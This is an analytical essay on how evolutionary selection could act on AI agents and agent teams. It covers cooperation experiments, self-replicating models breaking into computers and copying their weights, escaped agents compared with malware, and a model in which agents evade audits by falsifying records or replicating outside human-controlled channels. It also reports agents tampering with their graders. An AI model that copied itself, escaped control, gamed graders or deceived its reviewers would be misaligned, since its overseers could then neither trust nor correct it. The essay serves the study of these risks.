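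*EvoTeam* (2026) describes a library of lasting teams of agents. After a task, the software may revise a team's list of members, its rules for handing work between them, and each member's skills. The handover rules stay with the team, while an agent takes its skills into any other team it joins. New teams must pass an admission step to enter the library. A new team would be another team's daughter if it inherited that team's members or rules.

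Firms and agents can have conflicting interests, much as a body and its cells can. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) proposes a theory of selection at several levels of the economy, in which AI agents are units of selection, selected for accurate prediction and profit. Variant F, which skips identity checks, could spread through the company until fraud bankrupts it. The market would then select against F by eliminating the company, but this takes years, while the company chooses between agents every month.

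### What turns a group into an individual

Selection can act on groups without making them individuals. *Evolutionary Connectionism* quotes a test that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 1995 for when a transition in individuality has happened. Parts that could replicate independently before the transition can replicate only as part of the whole after it. The ancestors of mitochondria, for example, were free-living bacteria, but a mitochondrion can now multiply only inside a cell.

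Richard Michod, Godfrey-Smith and others have studied how a group becomes a unit of selection. Its parts have to cooperate, and something has to suppress conflict among them. The group reproduces through a bottleneck, such as a single egg cell, and some parts specialise in reproduction while others do the remaining work. Groups must also differ from one another in ways their offspring inherit.

In one team at the customer-service company, one agent talks to the customer, a second reads receipts, a third checks identities and a fourth issues refunds. The agents clearly cooperate, since none of them can complete a refund alone. Engineers designed this division of labour, whereas cells evolved theirs, but the criterion depends only on what the parts do.

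Whether conflict is under control depends on what the members inherit. All the cells in most animals descend from one fertilised egg, so a liver cell loses nothing, genetically, by leaving reproduction to eggs and sperm. *Multicellularity in animals* points out that, similarly, insect colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where a single female founded the colony and mated with one male for life. A worker in such a colony is as closely related to its siblings as it would be to its own offspring.

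If all four agents are exact copies of one package, they share every heritable trait. The same package spreads whichever agent the company copies, so selection cannot favour one over another.

Other sources of conflict remain. The four agents may build up different memories, and if the company passes on only the notes of whichever agent closes the most cases, an agent could benefit from withholding useful information from its teammates. Even in *EVOCHAMBER*, agents become different because they work on different tasks. If the software always picked the strongest three, only those three would gain experience, so it fills one of the three places by a rule that favours agents with little experience of the kind of task at hand. Agents with identical weights can also conflict when they work for different people, such as a buyer and a seller bargaining with each other.

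*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses David Queller's distinction between fraternal transitions, which unite relatives such as the cells of one body, and egalitarian transitions, which unite unrelated partners such as a cell and its mitochondria. A team built from several companies' models is of the egalitarian kind. One model can gain copies by replacing another, and the models have no identical inheritance to prevent this conflict. Biologists disagree about how much conflict matters among relatives. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* notes a recent suggestion that suppressing conflict plays only a marginal role in fraternal transitions, which the biologist Andrew Bourke accepts only in a narrow sense.

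The bottleneck matters because it shifts variation from within individuals to between them. A mutation in an egg is copied into every cell of the offspring, whereas one in the mother's liver isn't inherited. For an agent team, the bottleneck could be a template, a file that lists the members, their instructions and their handover rules. When the company builds a new team from the template, nothing the old agents learned on the job carries over. The team then reproduces even though none of its members does. But if the company staffs the new team with agents from the old one and keeps their notes, there is no bottleneck, and habits that helped one agent but harmed its team can pass to the new team.

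A template also provides a division of reproductive labour, in which it acts like a queen bee and the running agents like sterile workers. But an engineer can copy the receipt reader into any other team, so the parts can still replicate without the whole, and the team fails Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's test. *EvoTeam* encourages this copying so that teams can share skills. A team might pass the test if developers trained its members together for so long that none of them worked well with other agents.

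Teams can differ in heritable ways, since handover rules that stay with a team are a trait of the team. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), agents write memos about their teammates, then propose changes to the team's roles, prompts and constitution, a document that applies to the whole team. The software reverses a change if it clearly hurts results on tasks set aside for testing. This process improves one team over time, which is closer to learning than to selection. Selection among teams would require running several teams with different constitutions and copying the better ones.

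### Reproduction with outside help

An agent team can therefore meet most of the criteria, but only because people or their software do the copying. Needing outside help to reproduce does not rule out selection among teams. Rainey describes an experiment in which researchers made communities of bacteria reproduce. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains that differed only in whether their fluorescent marker was red or green. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 communities and moved two samples of about 100 cells from each remaining community into fresh wells.

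When the researchers chose the survivors at random, green bacteria, which grow faster, replaced the red ones within 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix, which looks yellow, mixed communities persisted, so selection among communities had overcome selection among cells. Heredity was poor because the strains did not interact and the mix in each sample depended on chance. If exactly half the cells in a community are red, a random sample of 100 will often contain as few as 45 or as many as 55.

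Rainey calls this kind of outside support scaffolding, and expects communities to need less of it as selection continues. Suppose one in ten daughter communities closely resembles its parent, and then a mutation raises that share to half by making red cells more likely to interact with green ones. Communities with the mutation will soon replace the rest. In computer models, some communities evolved heredity reliable enough that daughters still resembled their parents after the scaffold was gone.

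The customer-service company provides a scaffold for its agent teams in the same way. If it keeps copying whichever teams did best last month, it will tend to favour teams whose daughter teams perform as well as they did, because a team that succeeded through one agent's private notes will have daughter teams that do worse. Repeated selection could therefore make teams more cohesive even if nobody asked for cohesion. But a team would still need the company's help to reproduce until it could also get servers and start its own copies.

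### Selection with groups of 4 and 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested how group size affects what selection favours. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant running on a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Users gave the assistant either a Collective attitude, which puts the group first, or a Selfish one. The models had written thousands of strategies in advance, first in words and then as code, so the simulation could run without calling them again.

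Assistants played three games of 20 rounds in randomly formed groups, without communicating or knowing who had done what. In the public goods game, a player can keep one unit or contribute it, and everyone in the group gets an equal share of double the total contributions. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if enough of it is left.

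After playing at least four games, each user compared results with one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal payoffs give a 50% chance of copying, and the largest possible gap gives only 73%, so selection was fairly mild. Occasional random changes kept every type available. Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the last 100. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst total payoff the group could get to 100% for the best.

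| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why Collective users did better in small groups in two of the games. If half the population is Collective, a random group of 4 has a 1 in 16 chance of consisting entirely of Collective assistants. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion. All-Collective groups can do very well, and other users then copy their members. Because the groups break up after each game and leave no daughter groups, their success in this kind of selection is measured by how many copies their members leave.

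The results support this explanation less firmly than the contrast between the rows suggests. Without selection, random changes would keep the Collective share at about 50% on average, so only the common-pool game shows more Collective users than chance would produce. In the public goods game, contributors also get back less in larger groups, with half a unit returned in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Collective assistants would therefore have done worse in the larger groups even if all-Collective groups had been equally common.

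The simulation also leaves out the possibility that real users stay loyal to a brand, put off switching because of the expense or effort, or care about more than payoffs. Its main conclusion still seems sound. If people copy whichever assistants earn the most, and many assistants share a resource, selfish ones can take over and leave nearly everyone worse off.

### When the lowest contributor wins

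Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied another collective-risk game, this time with models that made every move themselves. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the total reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units in total.

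Whoever pays less than another player in the same game always has the higher expected payoff, provided p is below 1. If player i pays xᵢ and player j pays xⱼ, the difference in i's favour is

c · (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where c is 1 if the group reaches the target and 1 − p if it misses. Suppose p is 0.9, five players pay 20 and the sixth skips the last round and pays 18. The pool holds 118, so the group fails. The sixth player can expect 2.2 units and the others 2.0, whereas everybody would have had 20 if the sixth had paid in full. It has lost almost everything and still come out ahead of the rest of the group.

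One of the five models, Qwen3-235B, often played this way, usually paying 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always paid exactly 20. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen copy reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from games between every pair of models to calculate which model would prevail if agents copied more successful ones. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection gave Qwen the greatest weight. They then took each model's results in games with copies of itself and weighted them by how often that model would take over. With this weighting, groups reached the target in 47% of games at a 90% risk of catastrophe, compared with 76% for a model picked at random from the five.

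In a population of 30, whose members played in randomly mixed groups of six, selection instead favoured Gemini when the risk was 50% or 90%. At a 10% risk, Qwen won in both populations. The switch to Gemini appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. In the Price equation, a population with only one group has no between-group variation, so only differences within the group count. In a larger population, agents from failed groups can copy agents from successful ones. Population size also affected other parts of the calculation, and the winners could change if selection was weak or if Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models.

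The two experiments varied different things, so they only seem to disagree about whether small numbers help cooperation. Willis and colleagues varied group size within a population of 512, while Huynh and colleagues varied population size with groups of six. Cooperation did best when there were many small groups to compare. A company that runs a single team and keeps its highest earners creates the least favorable of these conditions for cooperation.

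Huynh and colleagues also cite a direct comparison by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), in which prompts selected for individual success collapsed into defection, while those selected for their group's success stayed cooperative.

A company also can't rely on agents to work well as a team just because they are identical copies. Six copies of Qwen had no heritable differences between them, yet they reached the target in only 2% of games because nearly all of them stopped contributing in the last round.

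### Could people and AI form one individual?

People could also become parts of a larger unit. Rainey thinks human societies are unlikely candidates by themselves. One society may expand and replace another, but societies, unlike beehives, do not produce daughters that resemble them, and individuals can gain by breaking rules that are burdensome to follow. A person combined with a personal AI is more promising, because people already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The combination still needs a rule for copying the AI part.

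Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. If the pairing of person and device affected how many children people had, selection would act on the two together. Families whose devices helped them raise more children would spread, and people would come to depend on the devices. The law could eventually become unnecessary, like the scaffold in the computer models. A state or religious group could also use the law to pass on algorithms that served its own ends.

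People have long passed on hammers, which can also affect survival, but Rainey argues that AI and its user can adapt to each other much faster because AI can learn from the user and respond immediately.

Rainey and Hochberg argued more broadly in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (PNAS, 2025) that growing dependence could join people and AI into one unit of selection. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in such a unit might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

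Dependence alone is not enough to make people and AI a combined individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways AI could become involved in human evolution. AI systems could persist and change the conditions under which people evolve, without reproducing themselves. They could form lineages of their own and enter partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host cells. Or parents could pass AI on to their children. Only the last two could produce a combined individual, because only they allow the combination to reproduce and have heredity.

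Rainey places today's large language models in the first category and describes their condition as "persistence without descent". That description fits a company's main model, which its developer keeps updating, better than it fits the open models on Hugging Face, which have many descendants. But those descendants are not created when people have children, so they are not part of a human family's inheritance either.

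There is also no rule linking a child's AI to its parents' AI, and current products make one hard to establish. If most families use the same few models, the models add little to the differences between families. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year, a model would change about 150 times in a 30-year generation. Parents could more plausibly pass on a personal memory, but it would have to keep working with each new model.

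The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper states conditions for recognising a transition and does not predict one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that a unit of selection need not have a single mind. Shi ranks the integration of people and AI on a five-step scale and lists the highest step, in which people and AI jointly maintain and revise a shared understanding of events over time, as "not established".

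### Firms that leave daughter firms

Firms might become reproducing units sooner than families, because a new firm doesn't have to wait for a child to grow up. Rainey points out that firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. Much of what makes a firm distinctive lies in its staff's habits and knowledge, which are hard to copy. If a firm moved its routines, training methods and decisions into a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system elsewhere and recruit new people around it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour firms that most reliably produced others like themselves.

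Suppose the customer-service company sets up a branch in another country with the same agents, rules and notes, and hires twelve local people. The company has grown if headquarters pays the branch's debts and makes its decisions, but it has reproduced if the branch has separate owners, can go bankrupt on its own and can serve as the model for further branches.

Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI system's routines. The partner that starts a transition need not end up in charge of it. In the usual account of how complex cells arose, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. People built the AI, but they could still end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate.

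The comparison is weaker in one respect, because people can decide who may copy a firm's AI system and on what terms, whereas mitochondria could not change the conditions under which cells reproduced. People would keep that power only while copying required their permission.

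## When selection favours variants that spread themselves

An agent can gain copies in three ways. An operator, such as the customer-service company, may copy it because doing so is profitable. Users may pass on its prompts or its persona, the character a chatbot adopts in conversation, or the agent may copy itself. Each route can favour a self-propagating variant, one whose behaviour increases the number of its copies, whether or not it intends this. Only self-copying requires the agent to have the technical ability to replicate.

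Suppose engineers ask their programming agent which model to build a new product on, and one variant recommends its own model more often than its rivals recommend theirs. If the engineers sometimes take the advice, that variant gains copies without having to copy any files itself.

Operator copying and self-copying differ in who decides to make the copy, though the agent may do the work in both. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 essay about agents that spread by copying their own text files, describes a hypothetical owner who tells an agent to set up a second copy of itself on a rented server and then goes to sleep. This is operator copying because the owner chose to have a second copy, even though the agent does all the work overnight. If the agent then makes a third copy that nobody asked for, that is self-copying.

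### Personas that spread through users

In 2025, people began to report chatbot personas that urged users to spread them, for example by posting a prompt that would bring out the same persona in someone else's chatbot. *Personality self-replicators* mentions these "spiral personas" but distinguishes them from its own subject because they need people to spread them. They work much like chain letters, which contain an instruction to copy them, and they too can spread whether or not their claims are true.

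The reports are reasonable evidence that people have passed such text on, but weak evidence that selection shaped it. Two personas may resemble each other because one descends from the other, or because many people were talking to the same model and similar conversations brought out a similar character each time. Some reports may also be fake. When Moltbook, a supposed social network for AI agents, became popular in early 2026, it was hard to tell which posts people had faked, which they had prompted heavily and which the agents had produced more or less spontaneously. The same is true of screenshots of a persona that asks to be shared.

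In a better test, researchers could give the posted prompts to some fresh chatbots and ordinary prompts of the same length to others, then count how often the persona appears and asks its user to pass it on. If some wordings produce this behaviour more often than others, get reposted more as a result, and stay the same when people repost them, then Lewontin's three conditions hold.

The campaign to save GPT-4o is better documented, but it kept the model available for longer without clearly giving it descendants. The campaign can also be explained without assuming that GPT-4o asked anyone to take part.

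### When a line of copies grows

By any of these routes, a line of copies grows only if each copy more than replaces itself. Let m be the average number of copies that a working copy makes, and s the chance that each new copy survives long enough to make copies in turn. One working copy then leads, on average, to

R = m · s

working copies in the next generation, and N of them lead to N · Rⁿ after n generations. The line grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, the reproduction number, to judge whether an outbreak will spread.

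Suppose every working agent makes three copies.

| Chance that a copy survives to copy again | R | 100 agents after ten generations | Chance that one founder's line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 35 | 100% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 619 | 56% |

The 56% may seem high for a line that grows on average. Call this chance q. A founder's line dies out only if all three of its copies come to nothing. Each copy does so either by failing straight away, which has a 60% chance, or by surviving and founding a line that later dies out, which has a chance of 0.4 times q. If the copies survive or fail independently,

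q = (0.6 + 0.4q)³,

and the smallest solution is about 0.56. The danger is concentrated in the first few generations, when there are few copies to lose. With ten founders, the chance that every line dies out is only 0.3%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for software, because identical copies have identical weaknesses. If a founder's three copies always survive or fail together, R is still 1.2, but the equation becomes q = 0.6 + 0.4q³ and the chance of extinction rises to 82%. Personas are especially exposed to shared failure, because when a developer retires a model, every persona that depends on it can end on the same day.

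### What selection needs besides growth

Selection favours spreading only when agents differ in how well they spread and their copies inherit the difference, so population growth alone is not enough. This is why Hintze denies that agents evolve by copying their weights exactly.

Suppose most agents have a 40% chance of surviving to copy again, and 1% carry a heritable change that raises it to 45%. Their R is 1.35 instead of 1.2, so their numbers relative to the other agents grow by a factor of 1.125 each generation. The changed agents make up half the population after about 39 generations.

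Selection can also act on a line that is dying out. This may be the more important case, since the first self-copying agents will probably be bad at copying themselves. With 30% survival, a founder leaves nine working descendants on average before the line ends. Suppose each descendant has a 1% chance of a heritable change that raises survival to 40%. Then about 3% of founders will start a line that keeps growing. One escaped agent would probably leave no lasting line, but with a hundred unrelated escapes, the chance of at least one is about 97%. So if copies can vary, an R just below 1 is less safe than it appears.

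### How well AI systems can copy themselves

For a long time, nobody knew of an AI system that could copy itself even once. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues reported that an agent built on an openly available model from Meta had produced a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one built on an openly available model from Alibaba had done so in 90%. The agents already had access to the place where the copy would go. A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, accepted that the copying had worked but called the task rather trivial, because it took about 30 steps of a kind that language models were known to do well. It also noted that there had been few trials.

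Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) broke the ability to self-replicate into parts. Their benchmark, RepliBench, published in April 2025, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. They found no credible threat from the models of the time, though the models were improving quickly. Models were good at obtaining computing power but poor at setting up copies and keeping them running. UK AISI pointed out that a model that succeeded on every part might still fail at the whole, because errors accumulate over a long sequence.

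A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence, including breaking into the computer that would hold the copy. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. Both Claude models were copying a Qwen model's weights because they had no access to their own. In a separate demonstration, one instruction to the smaller Qwen model led to a chain of three copies on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

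The researchers told the agents to replicate, gave them the tools and pointed them at computers with a deliberate weakness and no defences. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents spreading on their own. Each copy in the chain had only one target, so the chain could not branch. At a 33% success rate per target, a copy would have to try more than three equally weak targets to bring R above 1. A larger Qwen model succeeded only 6% of the time at the third link of a chain, and at that rate a copy would need 17 targets.

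These figures measure ability, but selection for spreading also depends on how readily an agent tries to copy itself. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs on the first target. But Air and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which more than half the models tested attempted to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a suitable computer cluster. If that readiness varies between variants and persists through fine-tuning, self-copying would spread it.

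### Anthropic's warning

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a warning that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) bases the warning on several experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, described in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researchers themselves split one model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer would take nearly 13 minutes.

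The closest thing to full replication took place in an isolated network of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, directed the copying and reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes how the setup helped GLM-5.2. The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it.

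The devices received a smaller model, with 8 billion weights. The model that did the copying was therefore not copying itself, and the smaller one could not have continued the process alone. Anyone could have stopped the process by switching off one server, whereas a real replicator would be hard to stop because it would have no central off switch. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency and that the setup was built to succeed. That describes this test fairly, but Air and colleagues had already shown a model breaking into other computers and copying its own weights there, on data-centre hardware. Nobody has shown a model small enough for cheap devices completing the cycle on them.

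Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say replicators might be possible soon after. The first replicators would be weak and slow, taking a day or more to make each copy. Stanciuc reports that even a network the size of Kimwolf, which has over two million hijacked devices, would have only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 processors.

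According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, an agent with 9 billion weights had a 45% chance of getting a model running on unfamiliar devices. When an agent failed, a fresh one took over with its predecessor's notes, and the success rate over later generations was between 61% and 84%. If nothing else changed, this increase would multiply R by 1.4 to 1.9. Agents improved by inheriting what earlier ones had learned, without selection between lines. But if copies on different devices kept different notes, some lines would spread faster than others and pass the advantage on, so self-copying agents could evolve even with identical weights.

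Agents that copy only text could replicate more easily. *Personality self-replicators* estimates that the files that make one popular kind of agent distinctive total about 50 kilobytes, whereas a large model's weights can take up a terabyte, some 20 million times as much. Such an agent would run on a company's model, so it would need money to pay for access, and the company could cut it off. But it could vary freely, because most edits to its text would leave a working agent. The essay predicts that this kind of replicator will appear sooner than one that carries its own weights, and will do less harm.

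Meanwhile, developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but that the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

### What evolved in Tierra

Tierra, the sealed digital world that Müller and colleagues cite, offers some evidence of what unsupervised copying produces. The biologist Thomas Ray created it around 1990 and started it with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Random errors soon produced other programs, including a parasite of 45 instructions that had lost the part that does the copying and used a neighbour's instead. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so the parasite multiplied quickly while it had hosts nearby. As hosts became scarce, its R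 fell. Boudry lists deception and arms races among the later results in this and similar worlds.

The parasite succeeded by dropping a resource-intensive part of its ancestor. For a self-copying AI agent, the equivalent would be the useful work it was built to do, because that work takes time away from copying. Selection would favour copies that did less of it, unless the work paid for their servers.

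A reader of Boudry's essay saw reason for optimism in the fact that escaped agents would descend from tame ones, much as feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. Ancestry surely matters at first, and agents might stay as polite as the model they came from for a few dozen generations. But a trait that no longer helps its bearers can erode, as the short story did in one of Hintze's lineages, and it will erode faster if it hinders spreading.

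We can't infer from Tierra whether AI agents will reach this point, because Ray supplied the computer, the memory and the mutations. The original program could already copy itself reliably and had an R above 1 from the start, which nobody has shown for an AI agent outside a laboratory.

### The comparison with computer viruses

Malware has copied itself across computers for decades despite efforts to remove it. Boudry considers it the closest analogue to AI agents outside human control. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code to delay detection. But defenders catch up long before every computer is infected, and malware has never caused a true catastrophe. Boudry expects the same of escaped AI agents, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt them down. In nature, too, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. On this view,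 escaped agents would threaten humanity only if one improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which Boudry thinks very implausible.

Boudry thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually release self-replicating agents, by accident or on purpose, and that it would then be very hard to eliminate them all. Malware can be similarly hard to eliminate. In 2021, authorities from eight countries seized the servers behind a program called Emotet and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

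Boudry's own work with Friederich reveals a weakness in the comparison. Most computer viruses have no source of new variation, so when one stops working, a person usually has to write the next. The past few decades have therefore been a contest between human programmers, and we can learn little from them about a contest with something that adapts by itself.

AI agents can already do some of that adapting. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, released into an isolated network of varied machines. Single agents often failed to break in, but the population did well because working copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attempt succeeded. This persistence raised m in the growth condition, even though each attempt had a low chance of success. Closing one weakness can stop a conventional worm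 that depends on it, but an agent may look for another.

A clean record over several decades is also limited evidence about programs that can do more. A virus can do only what its author wrote into it, while a capable agent could earn money, persuade people to help it, or change its plans when someone interferes. These abilities will grow as models improve.

Other differences favour defenders. A conventional virus may be only a few kilobytes long, but an agent that carries its weights has to move gigabytes. Internet providers could notice that much traffic between devices that normally have no reason to communicate. The agent also needs far more computing power than a virus, which may slow its hosts enough for their owners to investigate. Defenders can also run much stronger models than any that fit on hijacked television boxes.

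Boudry's comparison is therefore a good guide to the small, slow replicators in Anthropic's forecast, which would probably be a lasting and expensive nuisance. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". The comparison becomes less reliable as the agents become more capable, and it depends on defenders being able to find them.

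## When selection favours variants that evade oversight

Defenders can remove only the agents they find, so the survivors tend to be the ones that are hard to find. The same thing can happen among agents that never copy themselves. Suppose the customer-service company starts auditing its agents after discovering that variant F skips identity checks. Reviewers read a sample of each variant's records, and the company makes fewer copies of any variant whose records show skipped checks. A new variant, G, also skips checks but records them as done. The reviewers see nothing wrong, so the company keeps copying G.

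G is an oversight-evading variant, meaning that it keeps gaining copies because its overseers fail to detect or correct behaviour they would reject. A variant can evade oversight without intending to. For example, it might mislead customers only in Portuguese when none of the reviewers reads Portuguese.

### Four conditions

Selection favours evasion only if four things are true. First, the tendency has to be heritable. If a database fault caused G's false entries, copying G would not produce successors that falsify records. Second, detected misbehaviour has to reduce how often a variant is copied. If the company read the records and did nothing, F would do as well as G. Third, detection has to be imperfect, since a false entry gains G nothing if reviewers always detect it. Fourth, evading has to put a variant at less of a disadvantage than complying would.

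Honest variants can be punished by mistake, a disadvantage that is easy to underestimate. If reviewers sometimes take a genuine check for a skipped one, honest variants lose copies too, and evasive variants can outcompete them even when evasion takes more effort than honest work. Evasion often takes less effort, because an agent can write a false entry in a few words instead of doing a real identity check, which means asking the customer a question and waiting for the answer.

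### Incidents and selection

An agent that deceives its overseers does not necessarily leave more descendants as a result. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. The incident was serious, but most running agents leave no descendants. It would count as selection only if variants differed heritably in how readily they tampered and OpenAI built more successors from those that tampered more. If OpenAI responded by retraining or dropping the model, tampering reduced the number of copies it left.

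The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed markers from its logs came closer to being an example of such selection, because that system selects high-scoring agents to produce offspring. But one agent's successful cheating is not evidence that cheating agents multiplied faster than honest ones.

Showing that G's false records helped it spread requires counting each variant's descendants with and without audits. Suppose the company audits only half its branches, and each branch copies its own best agents. If G outgrows both F and the honest variants in the audited branches but not in the others, its advantage comes from getting past the audit. If G does equally well everywhere, it is spreading because skipping checks saves time, and its false records make no difference.

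Rana and Singh make a similar distinction for regulators. They want risk assessments to cover whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as whether the model itself is deceptive.

### Four responses to a penalty

Lo and Zhao calculate which response to oversight spreads fastest. In their model, an agent can provide a service to people, in which case it replicates less, or be self-directed and put everything into replication. Overseers judge each agent and, if they consider it self-directed, reduce its copies by a fraction π, the penalty. They misjudge either kind of agent with probability ε. This part of the model leaves out rewards for good conduct and accidents that hit all agents at once.

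If m is the number of copies a self-directed agent would leave without any penalty, the four types multiply each cycle by these factors:

| Type | What it does | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Serves itself openly | m · [1 − (1 − ε)π] |
| Compliant | Serves people, at a cost c | m · (1 − c) · (1 − επ) |
| Apparently compliant | Serves itself and pays a cost d to look compliant | m · (1 − d) |
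| Escaping | Serves itself and pays a cost e to replicate outside the channels people control | m · (1 − e) |

At the company, F is self-directed, an honest variant is compliant, and G is apparently compliant. An escaping variant might run copies of itself on rented servers. The apparently compliant and escaping types incur no penalty.

With perfect judgement, compliance beats open self-direction as soon as the penalty exceeds the cost of complying. Errors make this harder, because some self-directed agents go unpunished and some compliant ones lose copies. Compliance then wins only if

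(1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives the lower bound

π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε).

There is also an upper bound, because a harsher penalty makes every mistaken punishment more expensive for compliant agents and costs the evaders nothing. Let k be the smaller of the two evasion costs, d and e. Compliance beats both forms of evasion while

(1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − k,

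which rearranges to

π < (k − c) / (ε(1 − c)).

Lo and Zhao illustrate this with a compliance cost of 0.10, an error rate of 0.10, a cost of 0.15 for looking compliant and a cost of 0.20 for escaping. The lower bound is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper bound is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. The table shows growth factors, divided by m, at three penalties.

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
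|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Apparently compliant | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escaping | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Apparently compliant |

At a penalty of 0.9, the openly self-directed type almost disappears within a few cycles. The apparently compliant type replaces the compliant type much more slowly, because it leaves only 3.8% more copies per cycle. If it starts at 1% of an otherwise compliant population, it takes about 124 cycles to reach half. During that time the company's own figures would improve, because reviewers wrongly flag 10% of compliant agents but none of the apparently compliant ones. The share of flagged agents therefore falls towards zero as the compliant type disappears.

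More accurate judgement widens the range of penalties that work. With the other costs unchanged, the bounds are as follows.

| Error rate | Lowest penalty that works | Highest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.104 | No limit |
| 5% | 0.110 | No limit |
| 10% | 0.123 | 0.556 |
| 20% | 0.161 | 0.278 |
| 30% | None works | None works |

Even a penalty that removes every copy of a flagged agent favours compliance if the reviewers' error rate is below about 5.6%, but no penalty does if the rate is above about 27%. So a company that does not know how often its reviewers are wrong cannot tell whether a stricter penalty will help.

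The example assumes that looking compliant takes more effort than complying. If it takes less, the upper bound is negative, and no penalty favours compliance, however rarely reviewers misjudge honest agents. This may well be true of G's identity checks. It is less likely in programming, where making a faulty program pass thorough tests can be harder than writing a working one.

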